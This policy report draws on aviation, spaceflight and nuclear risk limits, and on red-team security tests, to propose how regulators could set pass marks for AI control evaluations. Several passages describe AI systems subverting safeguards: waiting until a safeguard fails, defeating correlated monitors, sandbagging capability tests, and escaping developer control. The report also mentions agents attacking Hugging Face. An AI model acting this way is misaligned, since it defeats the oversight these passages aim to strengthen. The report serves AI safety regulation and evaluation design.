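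Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Requirements*, an operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public, meaning the average over many launches, is at most 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty therefore counts the same as a 1 in a million chance of 100 casualties. The chance that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty must also be at most 1 in a million. For people who work at neighbouring launch operations, this individual limit is 1 in 100,000.

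Operators must keep the total risk from falling debris, toxic release and distant blast effects within a single limit. Reentry has its own limit, which the FAA separated from the launch limit in an earlier revision of the rules.

Because an average can hide a small chance of a very bad accident, the Code of Federal Regulations adds protection against high-consequence events. An operator can comply by having a system for aborting the flight, by demonstrating enough reliability, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable type of failure would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. The casualty limit resembles a pass mark for a control evaluation more closely than anything in the airliner rules, because the operator assumes that the rocket has failed and estimates the consequences, just as evaluators assume an attempt at subversion.

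The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety has argued for the same general limits of 1 in 10,000 per launch and 1 in a million per person. It wanted the yearly risk to the public from launches to be a third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground, which people already live with. This comparison holds only for a given number of launches per year.

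The United States had 217 commercial launches in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*. If each had carried the maximum risk allowed, the public could have expected one casualty about every 46 years. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. At the same limit, that would mean an average of one casualty a year, even if every operator obeyed the rules.

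The FAA proposed eight changes to its launch rules in October and November 2026. As ExecutiveGov and AVweb describe them, they cover things such as paperwork, safety analyses and when to abort a flight, and none would cap the yearly total.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

An AI regulator could scale its limits to severity, with a separate pass mark for each kind of prohibited outcome, but it could not copy the FAA's classes unchanged. The FAA's worst class starts at two deaths, far below California's severity threshold for AI, and it treats two deaths the same as several hundred. AI developers worry about harms much larger than a plane crash, and the FAA has no figures for those.

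Setting a total risk and dividing it up is also a good idea, and the launch rules show what happens without a total. Suppose a regulator would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain catastrophe from all AI deployments together. With 100 similar deployments, each could have a limit of 1 in a million per year. If the number grew to 1,000, the regulator would have to cut each limit to 1 in 10 million or accept ten times the total risk. An AI regulator would probably have to revisit its assumed number of deployments every year, whereas the British regulators could keep their assumption of 100 conditions for decades.

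The regulator would also need a unit of exposure, like aviation's flight hour. A limit per year of deployment would treat one running copy of a system the same as a million copies, although a million copies have far more opportunities to cause harm. A limit per hour of operation for each copy would account for this, but the total risk would then grow with use unless the regulator capped it separately.

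If a failure matters only during certain phases of flight, such as landing, the FAA requires its risk to meet the limit during those phases. The manufacturer cannot lower the figure by averaging over hours of safe cruising. Similarly, if an AI system spends 99% of its time on tasks where subversion could do little damage, a regulator should apply the limit to the other 1%.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules on hidden failures because an aircraft could previously be certified even if a hidden failure could combine with a second one to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such failures where practical. Where they cannot, the FAA suggests keeping the chance that the hidden failure is already present to about 1 in 1,000. For example, if a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, someone should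 check it at least every 100 hours. Developers could schedule checks of AI monitoring systems in the same way, at least for ordinary breakdowns.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The British regulators started from an existing accident rate. An AI regulator has no record of catastrophes from subversion, so it has no such rate to divide up. It could compare AI with other risks that people live with, as the space safety association did for launches. But airline passengers choose to fly, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI. That seems a reason to set a stricter limit, though it does not determine how much stricter.

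The FAA exempts certain cabin safety equipment from its probability limits because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out how likely each scenario is. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations that the equipment is reliable. An AI regulator would be doing much the same if it set its pass mark directly, without deriving it from a risk threshold.

Aircraft designers also depend on failures being independent. No practical test could show directly that a system fails only once in a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the rates of its parts. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million attempts, but if the same weakness defeats both, they fail together once in 1,000.

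The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Independence would be hard to show for most AI control arrangements, because the AI system itself could be the common cause of the failures. A system that has deliberately defeated one safeguard is probably trying to defeat the next one too. A regulator should therefore ask for the attack success rate against all the safeguards together, and be very suspicious of a figure that a developer got by multiplying the separate rates for each safeguard.

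Finally, the probability limits for aircraft assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure. The FAA expects manufacturers to consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage. A bird strike is no more likely on a flight when the backup system is broken, whereas an AI system intent on subversion might wait for such an opportunity. Its average failure rate over ordinary use could therefore be far lower than its success rate when it chose to act.

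## What risk do nuclear regulators accept, and how firm are their limits?

Nuclear regulators had seen very few serious accidents when they set their limits, whereas the regulators who set Concorde's limit knew roughly how often airliners crashed. The nuclear regulators therefore looked at other risks that people live with, such as car crashes and cancer, and asked how much a power station could reasonably add. An AI regulator might have to start the same way.

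The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses numerical goals to guide its decisions but does not decide by them alone. Its British counterpart treats one figure as a limit and also requires operators to reduce the risk further, as far as is reasonable.

### One-tenth of one per cent

US law has required "adequate protection" of the public since 1954, and Congress left the regulator to define the term. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, describes how regulators worked before they used probabilities. They imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of defence. No method existed for calculating the risk from the standard type of US reactor until 1975. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the NRC's expert advisory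 committee recommended numerical safety goals.

The NRC settled on its goals in 1986, after a two-year trial of an earlier version. The main goals are in words. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk" from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. "Significant" is as vague as "material" or "adequate" in the AI bills, but the NRC added two numerical objectives:

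- For an average person living within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Multiplying these percentages by the death rates for accidents and cancer turns them into probabilities. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 gives the results as 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for cancer death. This implies that an American's ordinary chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 2,000 from an accident and about 1 in 500 from cancer.

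The NRC chose 0.1% by judgement. It thought this was low enough that people near a plant would have "no special concern" about it, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. Because the limit is tied to other risks, it would halve if medicine halved the number of cancer deaths, although radiation would be no more harmful than before.

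Both objectives limit the risk to each person, so they do not become stricter when more people live nearby. This would be a serious weakness in a limit for AI, and an AI regulator would also need to limit total harm. Suppose a system had a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone alive. Each person's risk would be 5 in 10 million, which just meets the NRC's figure for prompt death, yet the expected toll would be about 4,000 deaths a year.

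### Turning a neighbour's risk into a reactor's

To calculate a neighbour's risk, analysts must trace an accident from the first fault to a death. They use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. They then estimate whether the containment building would hold, where the wind would carry the radioactive material and how many people would leave in time. These later estimates are very uncertain, and they depend on the site as well as the reactor.

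The NRC therefore wanted a simpler figure that depended only on the plant. In 1986 it suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), but it never managed to define "large". By 1993 its staff had found that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to support, and the NRC let them stop working on one.

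The NRC now relies on two other figures. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning one that escapes before people nearby can get away, should happen less than once in 100,000. NRC staff worked the second figure out from existing risk assessments, as the rate that would meet the objective for prompt death. The numbers fit together if an average person living within a mile has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of being killed promptly by such a release:

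1/100,000 × 1/20 = 5/10,000,000 per year

| Level | Limit | What an analyst has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in words | No significant additional risk | Nothing, because "significant" has no figure |
| Prompt death of a neighbour | 5 in 10 million per year | Reactor, containment, weather, population and evacuation |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Reactor, containment and time needed to evacuate |
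| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Reactor |

An attack success rate, like the core-damage figure, is easier to estimate than the harm people care about but several steps removed from it. A regulator deriving a pass mark would need to work out those steps and could get them wrong, as happened with the "large release" figure. The NRC had proposed a round number for its staff to examine, and seven years later the staff reported that it amounted to a much stricter policy, though the error could as easily have made it more lenient.

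The NRC's advisory committee also wanted separate figures for preventing an accident and for limiting its effects. It proposed that, if the core were damaged, there should be less than a 1 in 10 chance of a large release. With only an overall target, a designer could combine excellent protection for the core with a weak containment building, and the public would depend on a single estimate being right. An AI regulator could similarly set one threshold for how often safeguards stop an attack and another for how much damage a successful attack could do.

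### Why a plant can miss the goals and keep its licence

In 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were too uncertain for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. A plant gets its licence by complying with detailed regulations, and the NRC presumes that a compliant plant is adequately safe. Its advisory committee saw the goals mainly as a test of the regulations. If plants that followed all the rules still posed more risk than the goals allowed, the rules would be too weak.

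The figures do affect decisions about individual plants. Under guidelines that NRC staff proposed in 1997, the owner of a plant above either figure could be expected to propose only changes that reduced the risk or left it the same. The figures also matter when the NRC wants to order improvements beyond adequate protection. It must show that the improvements would make the plant substantially safer and that the safety gain justifies their cost. Cutting the core-damage rate by 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial. So a plant with an estimated rate of 3 in 10,000 a year can keep running, but its owner has less freedom to change it and the NRC has a stronger case for ordering improvements.

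This is a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate, because a small error in the calculation will rarely decide the outcome. However, it works only because the NRC has many other rules to fall back on. An AI regulator that treated its pass mark as one consideration among many would have to specify the others, and it would have little experience with any of them.

The NRC has also declined to tighten the figures as reactors improved. Designers of new reactors adopted a core-damage target of 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the NRC's. The NRC praised them but said it would not base new requirements on the industry's targets.

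### The British limits

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

HSE calls a risk tolerable when people put up with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it and still want it reduced. It calls a risk acceptable when people are content to leave it roughly as it is. This gives three bands. Above an upper limit, the risk is intolerable and no ordinary benefit can justify it. Below a much lower level, it is "broadly acceptable" and the regulator need not ask for improvements. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

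| Yearly risk of death | Applies to | Status | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Workers | Upper limit | High-risk groups in risky industries, such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Members of the public near any large industrial plant | Upper limit | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Members of the public near a new nuclear station | Benchmark | None |
| 1 in 1 million | Members of the public | Broadly acceptable | Being electrocuted at home |

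Under the ALARP duty, an operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a new pump would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it. Under ALARP, an operator close to the upper limit might still have to buy it, while one close to the broadly acceptable level probably would not, because HSE expects operators to spend proportionately more when the risk is higher. (An AI developer might want to count lost usefulness as a cost, which raises problems of its own.)

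Requiring operators to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) makes it less important to get the upper limit exactly right. If a limit is the only requirement, an operator that meets it with a risk of 1 in 11,000 has nothing more to do. Under ALARP, the same operator has to keep looking for improvements until the remaining ones are unreasonably expensive. But someone must judge what is reasonable for each plant, and a regulator with few experts will find it hard to argue with a company that says it has done enough.

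### Where the British figures came from

HSE first found that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted, with exceptions such as fishermen and divers. It then reasoned that members of the public should bear at most a tenth of that risk, which happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. The broadly acceptable level was low enough that people did not usually change their behaviour because of it.

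These comparisons show only that the figures are not outlandish. Miners choose their jobs, at least to some extent, and are paid for the risk, whereas a family living near a reactor may benefit no more from it than anyone else in the country. HSE recognised that people want much lower limits on risks that others impose on them, but that preference is consistent with a factor of 50 as well as a factor of ten.

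HSE took advice from outside experts, including a psychologist, a specialist in software reliability and the chairman of an industrial company. It also published the 1988 report for comment. The parliamentary record shows that 24 organisations and individuals had responded by July of that year, as had the official advisory committee on nuclear safety (Hansard, 1988). This was a small response, given that the report said final judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear it.

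A second public inquiry, into plans for a new reactor at Hinkley Point, probably had more influence. Michael Barnes, who conducted it, thought the risk to any member of the public should be at most 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE kept its limit of 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes' figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it said could broadly meet it. Because the benchmark applies to new plants, the regulator could set a stricter standard without closing old ones.

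Designers may aim for even lower risk. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety submission for a newer British reactor design, compares the design with targets set at the broadly acceptable level. Under HSE's guidance, meeting those targets is important support for a claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

HSE was less successful in limiting the risk of a very large accident. In its 1988 report, it suggested that a risk of one considerable accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. In 1992 it concluded that it could not set a maximum number of reactors, partly because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and partly because companies would propose new stations one at a time. It chose to limit the risk from each plant instead. Like the US rules on rocket launches, this approach allows the total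 risk to grow.

HSE wrote that operators must meet the basic standards for serious risks "at all costs", even if doing so puts them out of business. That sounds much firmer than the American goals. But a regulator can strictly enforce a numerical limit only if it can tell whether a plant exceeds it, and The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that HSE could not estimate the risks for older stations. HSE made the owners of those stations justify continued operation and carry out any reasonable improvements.

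### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's new licensing rules for reactors, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. The rules are optional (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*) and cover a wider range of reactor types than the older ones.

Risk assessment plays a larger role under Part 53 than under the older rules, where it mostly supplements other evidence. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants under Part 53 propose their own measures of risk and the level of performance they intend to reach, then show that their design protects the public. In effect, the applicant proposes the pass mark and the NRC decides whether to accept it.

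The numerical goals remain, but not as binding limits. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* notes that the NRC left the health objectives out of its binding requirements but still refers to them in the final rule. It criticizes the rule for having no single, transparent standard for what is safe enough. American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed a proposal about health objectives before finishing the rule, and that some people had found earlier drafts too rigid. The 1986 policy statement had not changed when the NRC published its history in August 2025.

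The NRC is also carrying out reforms under new executive orders and a law called the ADVANCE Act. Electric Energy Online (2026) describes these reforms as efforts to streamline the agency's work. The NRC's companion proposal to Part 53 would let applicants use earlier design approvals and tests by other government departments. Faster reviews and reliance on earlier evidence could each make the NRC more likely to accept a mistaken risk estimate, even though the level of risk it officially accepts would not change. This matters more when the applicant has also proposed the standard.

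Under Part 53, the applicant makes a proposal, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. The NRC can compare that proposal with decades of assessments of other reactors, but an AI regulator would have few earlier cases to compare.

### Estimates and accidents

The world's power reactors have accumulated very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, the equivalent of 400 reactors running for 50 years. If each had just met the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 per year, about two would have suffered core damage. The three best-known accidents damaged the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

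This is worse than the figure would suggest, but not by enough to refute it. If two accidents were expected, chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 900, so such a low rate is a poor assumption for past reactors. The record does not refute the lower estimates for new designs, because it comes mostly from older reactors and neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was under the NRC's rules.

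Counting reactors instead of accidents makes the record look worse, but the same tsunami caused all three reactor failures at Fukushima. An analyst who had multiplied the reactors' separate probabilities of failure would have thought it almost impossible for all three to fail together.

### Causes the models left out

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, has criticised plant risk assessments as inconsistent. Two plants in Tennessee, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, share a design and an owner, yet analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar. Recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. If analysts' choices can change an estimate that much, a plant that appears to meet the core-damage figure comfortably might exceed it. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric had been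 much less reliable in practice than estimated.

The NRC's advisory committee had conceded much of this in 1987, when it wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk" caused by poor data, imperfect understanding and incomplete analysis. It argued that regulators should leave enough margin in their rules to allow for the errors, and that they would still make more consistent decisions with risk estimates than without them. This argument supports using the estimates to compare designs or find weak points, but it gives little support for approving a plant because its estimate falls just under a limit. That may be why the NRC refused to use the figures that way.

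Human behaviour is especially difficult to model. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the plant's signals and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment. HSE acknowledged that mistakes based on a misunderstanding of the plant are too rare for anyone to predict their frequency, so it made an allowance for them. It judged that good design could keep such factors from raising the probability of a large release as much as tenfold. In 1988, for example, it calculated a chance of about 1 in a million a year for an uncontrolled release and widened this to a range between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

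HSE was similarly cautious about software. It accepted no claim that a computer system would fail less often than about once in 10,000 demands, however good the developer's evidence, and it required a simpler backup system for a computer that could shut down a reactor. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to credit any AI monitor with a miss rate below a fixed level, which would force developers to add other kinds of safeguards.

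HSE was more confident about natural hazards. It expected very unlikely events to add little to the calculated risk, because modern stations had such large margins of strength. The Fukushima accident casts some doubt on that view, although the station was older and its owner had put off building better tsunami defences.

American regulators also deliberately based their goals only on deaths, so an accident that forced thousands of people from their homes for decades but killed nobody would not breach them. After Fukushima, the NRC considered whether to give economic damage a larger role, and in 2013 it chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance. Anyone setting an AI risk threshold would likewise have to decide whether to count a system's escape from its developer's control without immediate harm to anyone.

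HSE's allowance of a factor of ten covered human mistakes, often made with good intentions, and HSE based it on experience of how such mistakes happen. Subversion is more like sabotage, which the NRC excluded from its goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

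## How do regulators set pass marks when the failure would be deliberate?

The NRC's safety goals leave out sabotage, but the agency still has to decide how well a nuclear plant must defend itself. It describes an attacker and requires the plant to be able to defeat that attacker, so nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is.

### Why accident statistics do not transfer

Engineers can estimate the yearly risk of an accident by multiplying how often a fault occurs, how often the safeguards fail to contain it and how much harm follows. They estimate how often faults occur from past records. But how often attacks occur depends on the attackers' intentions, which can change suddenly, and on the defences, because attackers avoid targets they think are well protected.

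For example, Lyman (2026) recounts in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that the Al Qaeda plotters behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was protected. An analyst estimating the chance of that attack would have needed to know about their mistake, and could not have used the plant's clean record to predict how it would have fared.

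The second figure changes too, because an attacker can wait until a safeguard is out of order.

Security regulators therefore tend to assume an attack will happen and ask whether the defences would hold, as designers of control evaluations do. Because no power station could hold off an army, regulators then have to decide how strong an attacker to assume.

### The attacker a plant must defeat

For US nuclear plants, this attacker is called the design basis threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes it as the most severe attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. It covers the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics, and the NRC bases it on assessments of how terrorist groups operate. The details are secret. In 2007, under a 2005 law, the NRC revised it to assume, among other things, that attackers could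 split into several teams and enter at several points.

The design basis threat also determines which attacks a plant does not have to be able to stop. According to Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC enlarged the assumed attacking force after 2001 but never required defences against jets or drones. He accepts that no practical defence exists against a hijacked jet, so leaving jets out was arguably realistic, but that reason does not obviously apply to drones.

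The NRC's security rules require "high assurance" that a plant's defences will work. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed replacing this phrase with "reasonable assurance", which safety regulation uses. The commissioners had decided in 2016 that the two were equivalent in practice and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The proposal attaches no number to either phrase, so the NRC specifies the attacker but not how reliably the plant must defeat it. The FAA does set a figure for reliability, but it assumes no opponent.

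The proposal would also change what the defenders have to prevent. They must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the new objective, they would have to prevent a release of radioactive material above set doses. The NRC argues that this suits reactors without conventional cores, and that existing plants could comply by continuing their current practices. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* objects that the rule would allow disasters worse than Three Mile Island. Whichever side is right, a regulator can loosen a pass mark by redefining the prohibited outcome, even if the assumed attacker stays the same.

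A plant could avoid most of the main physical security rule by showing that the specified attacker could not cause such a release even if no guard or operator responded. This is an inability argument, like the one about the robber who cannot walk, except that here the building's design makes the attacker unable to succeed.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock team attacks the plant and its guards try to stop them. US law has required them at least once every three years since 2005. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first spent a week at the plant studying its defences and, with advice from military special forces, designed attacks to probe its weak points. On a second visit, the mock attackers carried out these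 attacks with simulated weapons while a separate team of guards protected the real plant.

Inspectors choose a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the core or spent fuel. The exercise is a failure, rated "ineffective", if the attackers notionally destroy or disable everything in the set. It is "marginal" if the guards stop them after they get only part of the set, and "indeterminate" if something, such as a mistake by the people running the exercise, makes the outcome unreliable.

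In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel facility, and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. Plants did much worse in an earlier programme. Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and that 27 of them could not stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, although their owners had strengthened security beforehand.

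Lyman, a persistent critic of the NRC, agrees with the agency that plant security has improved significantly since then. But the public cannot tell how strong the mock attackers were in either period. Industry bodies also manage the attack teams, under the NRC's supervision, which makes the low failure rate somewhat less impressive.

So few exercises also cannot measure how reliable one plant's defences are. Guards who would lose one mock attack in five still have an 80% chance of winning a single one and a 64% chance of winning two in a row. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the NRC staff's proposal for reforming the exercises, recommended two per inspection because a single exercise might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners chose to keep one, the number in force since January 2026, along with an inspection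 of an exercise that the plant runs itself.

### What happens to a plant that loses

When a plant loses a mock attack, it must add temporary protections where needed and then fix the weakness. All eight ineffective exercises led to "green" findings, the NRC's lowest grade, which requires no further action from the regulator once the plant has corrected the problem. A plant can therefore keep running after losing a mock attack that would have melted its core, though more serious findings can bring extra inspections or even an order to shut down.

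This makes some sense because the exercises are artificial, and a plant can often correct a weakness faster than the NRC could revoke its licence. An older NRC *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* described the exercises as "not pass/fail inspections".

In April 2026 the commissioners went further and approved dropping the "effective" and "ineffective" labels. NRC staff had argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over how to plan the attacks. Under their proposal, losing an exercise would no longer count as a deficiency in itself. The NRC will still choose the targets, but plants can write the detailed scenarios, subject to its approval. After 2028, the NRC is to switch to watching a single exercise run by the plant (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Lyman calls that change "legally dubious".

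An official quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. He may well be right, because people who fear a bad mark have a reason to steer a test away from their weaknesses. But the NRC will also stop reporting formal outcomes to Congress, so outsiders will lose their best evidence of whether security is improving.

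A regulator that approves AI systems could not drop the labels in this way, because approval is itself a verdict. But it could hold one test in which developers look for weaknesses without being penalized for finding them, and another in which an independent red team decides whether the system passes.

### Undercover tests at airports

Unlike nuclear plants, airport screeners do not know when mock attackers are coming. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry banned items through checkpoints at dozens of airports. They succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, about 96%, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson did not confirm the reported 95% failure rate, because the results were classified, but other officials confirmed the findings to CNN.

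| Test | Number | Defenders failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, up to 1998 | 57 plants | 27 (47%) |
| Nuclear exercises, 2025 | 33 exercises | 2 (6%) |
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | 70 tests | 67 (96%) |

The two kinds of test use different methods, so the figures do not show that nuclear guards are 16 times better at their jobs. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* pointed out this difference when it made a similar comparison with the 2014 exercises. Guards who have had weeks to prepare show roughly the best they can do, while an undercover test shows how screeners perform on an ordinary day, which is what a real attacker would face. A regulator of AI could likewise ask for some tests at times unknown to the staff who review the system's work.

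Johnson reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. He also ordered new procedures, retraining and a re-evaluation of the equipment, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe* reported. None of these steps closed a checkpoint. Closing all of them would have stopped most air travel, so a threat to do so would not have been credible. A regulator can more credibly threaten to block a system if it tests the system before anyone depends on it.

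Later failures had even less effect. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that as of September 2018 the TSA's new process for fixing weaknesses had resolved none of the nine that the TSA's own testers had submitted since 2015, according to Defense Daily.

CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that, after another round of undercover tests, the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The agency then missed a 90-day deadline to respond. A senator quoted in WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026) said the agency had still taken no corrective action by April 2026. A rule that fixed the consequence of a failed test in advance would have made the result harder for officials to ignore.

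European banks undergo a related test called threat-led testing. Testers study which groups are likely to attack a particular bank, then imitate those groups' methods against its computer systems. Supervisors usually describe the result as a list of weaknesses for the bank to fix, not a pass or fail. Fitting the attacker to the target would make sense for AI too, because a system that writes software for a power company has different opportunities to cause harm than one that answers customers' letters.

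### Putting the attacker into an AI pass mark

A pass mark for a control evaluation could specify both the attacker and the highest success rate allowed. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the pass mark | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill | Six experienced red-teamers, assisted by AI models at least as capable as the one under test |
| Access | Full documentation of the safeguards, and permission to revise failed attempts |
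| Time | 60 working days |
| Budget | $2 million, including computing |
| Success rate | At most 1 success in 200 campaigns |

The last row means little without the first four. In the hypothetical system from earlier sections, the red team succeeded in 2 of 100 campaigns. That result is alarming if two junior employees achieved it in a week, but much more reassuring if specialists who knew every safeguard needed three months. A limit of 1 in 1,000 against amateurs could be easier to meet than a limit of 1 in 20 against experts, so a regulator should never negotiate the rate and the attacker separately.

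A regulator can also check most of these conditions by reading the red team members' CVs, inspecting the team's logs and reviewing its spending. The regulator has no comparable way to check a developer's estimate of how likely the system is to attempt subversion.

A maximum success rate for attacks would not be useful to the NRC, because each mock attack takes weeks to prepare and a plant faces only one or two every three years. An AI red team can repeat its campaigns hundreds of times, often at little extra cost, so a rate is more practical for AI than for nuclear plants.

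A regulator that specifies the attacker must still decide how much risk to accept. Assuming a stronger attacker means accepting less risk, but the specification alone does not show how much less. The choice is also harder for AI than for nuclear plants, because the NRC can study what terrorists have done, while there have been few incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

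An AI regulator could instead base the specification on the system's measured abilities. But if the system deliberately underperforms in capability tests, the regulator would assume too weak an attacker and the safeguards would pass too easily. A safer approach would be to set a minimum strength for the red team that capability tests could raise but not lower.

### Keeping the attacker up to date

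The main objection to this approach is that a specified attacker goes out of date. Before 2001, as Lyman recalls, people who worried about nuclear security thought mainly about vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults. Hardly anyone had planned for hijacked jets. AI systems change much faster than terrorist groups do, so safeguards that defeated last year's red team might not stop this year's model, even if the developer's approval is still valid.

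A regulator can periodically reassess the specification, as the NRC does with its design basis threat, but this works only if the revisions are fast enough. The NRC's 2007 revision came more than a year after Congress had ordered it, and in that time an AI developer might release several generations of models. An AI regulator would probably need to review its specification of the attacker at least twice a year, and again whenever a developer wanted to deploy a much more capable system.

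Approvals would also have to expire. Otherwise, a system approved against a weak attacker could stay in use for years after the regulator stopped considering that attacker realistic. Retesting costs money and may interrupt useful work, but developers could plan for it if they knew the dates in advance.

Revisions can also weaken a specification. When the NRC announced its 2026 proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past", and gave this as a reason to replace detailed requirements with more flexible ones. Lyman also thinks threats have changed, but he points to drones and AI-assisted cyberattacks as reasons for stricter security. An AI regulator could guard against gradual weakening by publishing its reasons whenever it reduced the red team's skill, access, time or budget, and by testing a few approved systems against both the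 old attacker and the new one.

Some of the updating could be automatic. Under the invented pass mark above, the red team gets AI models at least as capable as the one under test, so its tools would improve with each new system. Its human members would not improve at the same rate, and a red team weaker than the system it imitates could miss attacks even if the regulator had just revised the specification.

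## How does a control-test score become a yearly probability of harm?

A pass mark like the one in the previous section, with a named attacker and a maximum success rate, limits how often attacks work in a test. The public has more reason to care how likely the system is to hurt people in a given year. To get from one to the other, a regulator needs two more probabilities:

yearly risk = chance of an attempt × chance of success × chance of harm

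- The chance of an attempt is the probability that the system tries to subvert its safeguards at some point in the year.
- The chance of success is the probability that, if it tries, it achieves the prohibited outcome before anything stops it.
- The chance of harm is the probability that, if it succeeds, harm of the stated severity follows, such as more than 50 deaths.

A control evaluation estimates only the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds in getting past the controls. Touzet and colleagues similarly treat scores from capability tests as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. In the hypothetical evaluation from earlier sections, the red team succeeded in 2 of 100 campaigns. If the yearly chance of an attempt were 0.1, and the chance that a successful attempt leads to harm were also 0.1, the yearly risk would be 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 10,000.

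Cybersecurity analysts already use a chain like this. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe FAIR, a method that combines how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. They warn that FAIR and similar methods assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and do not account for an AI system that is itself the attacker.

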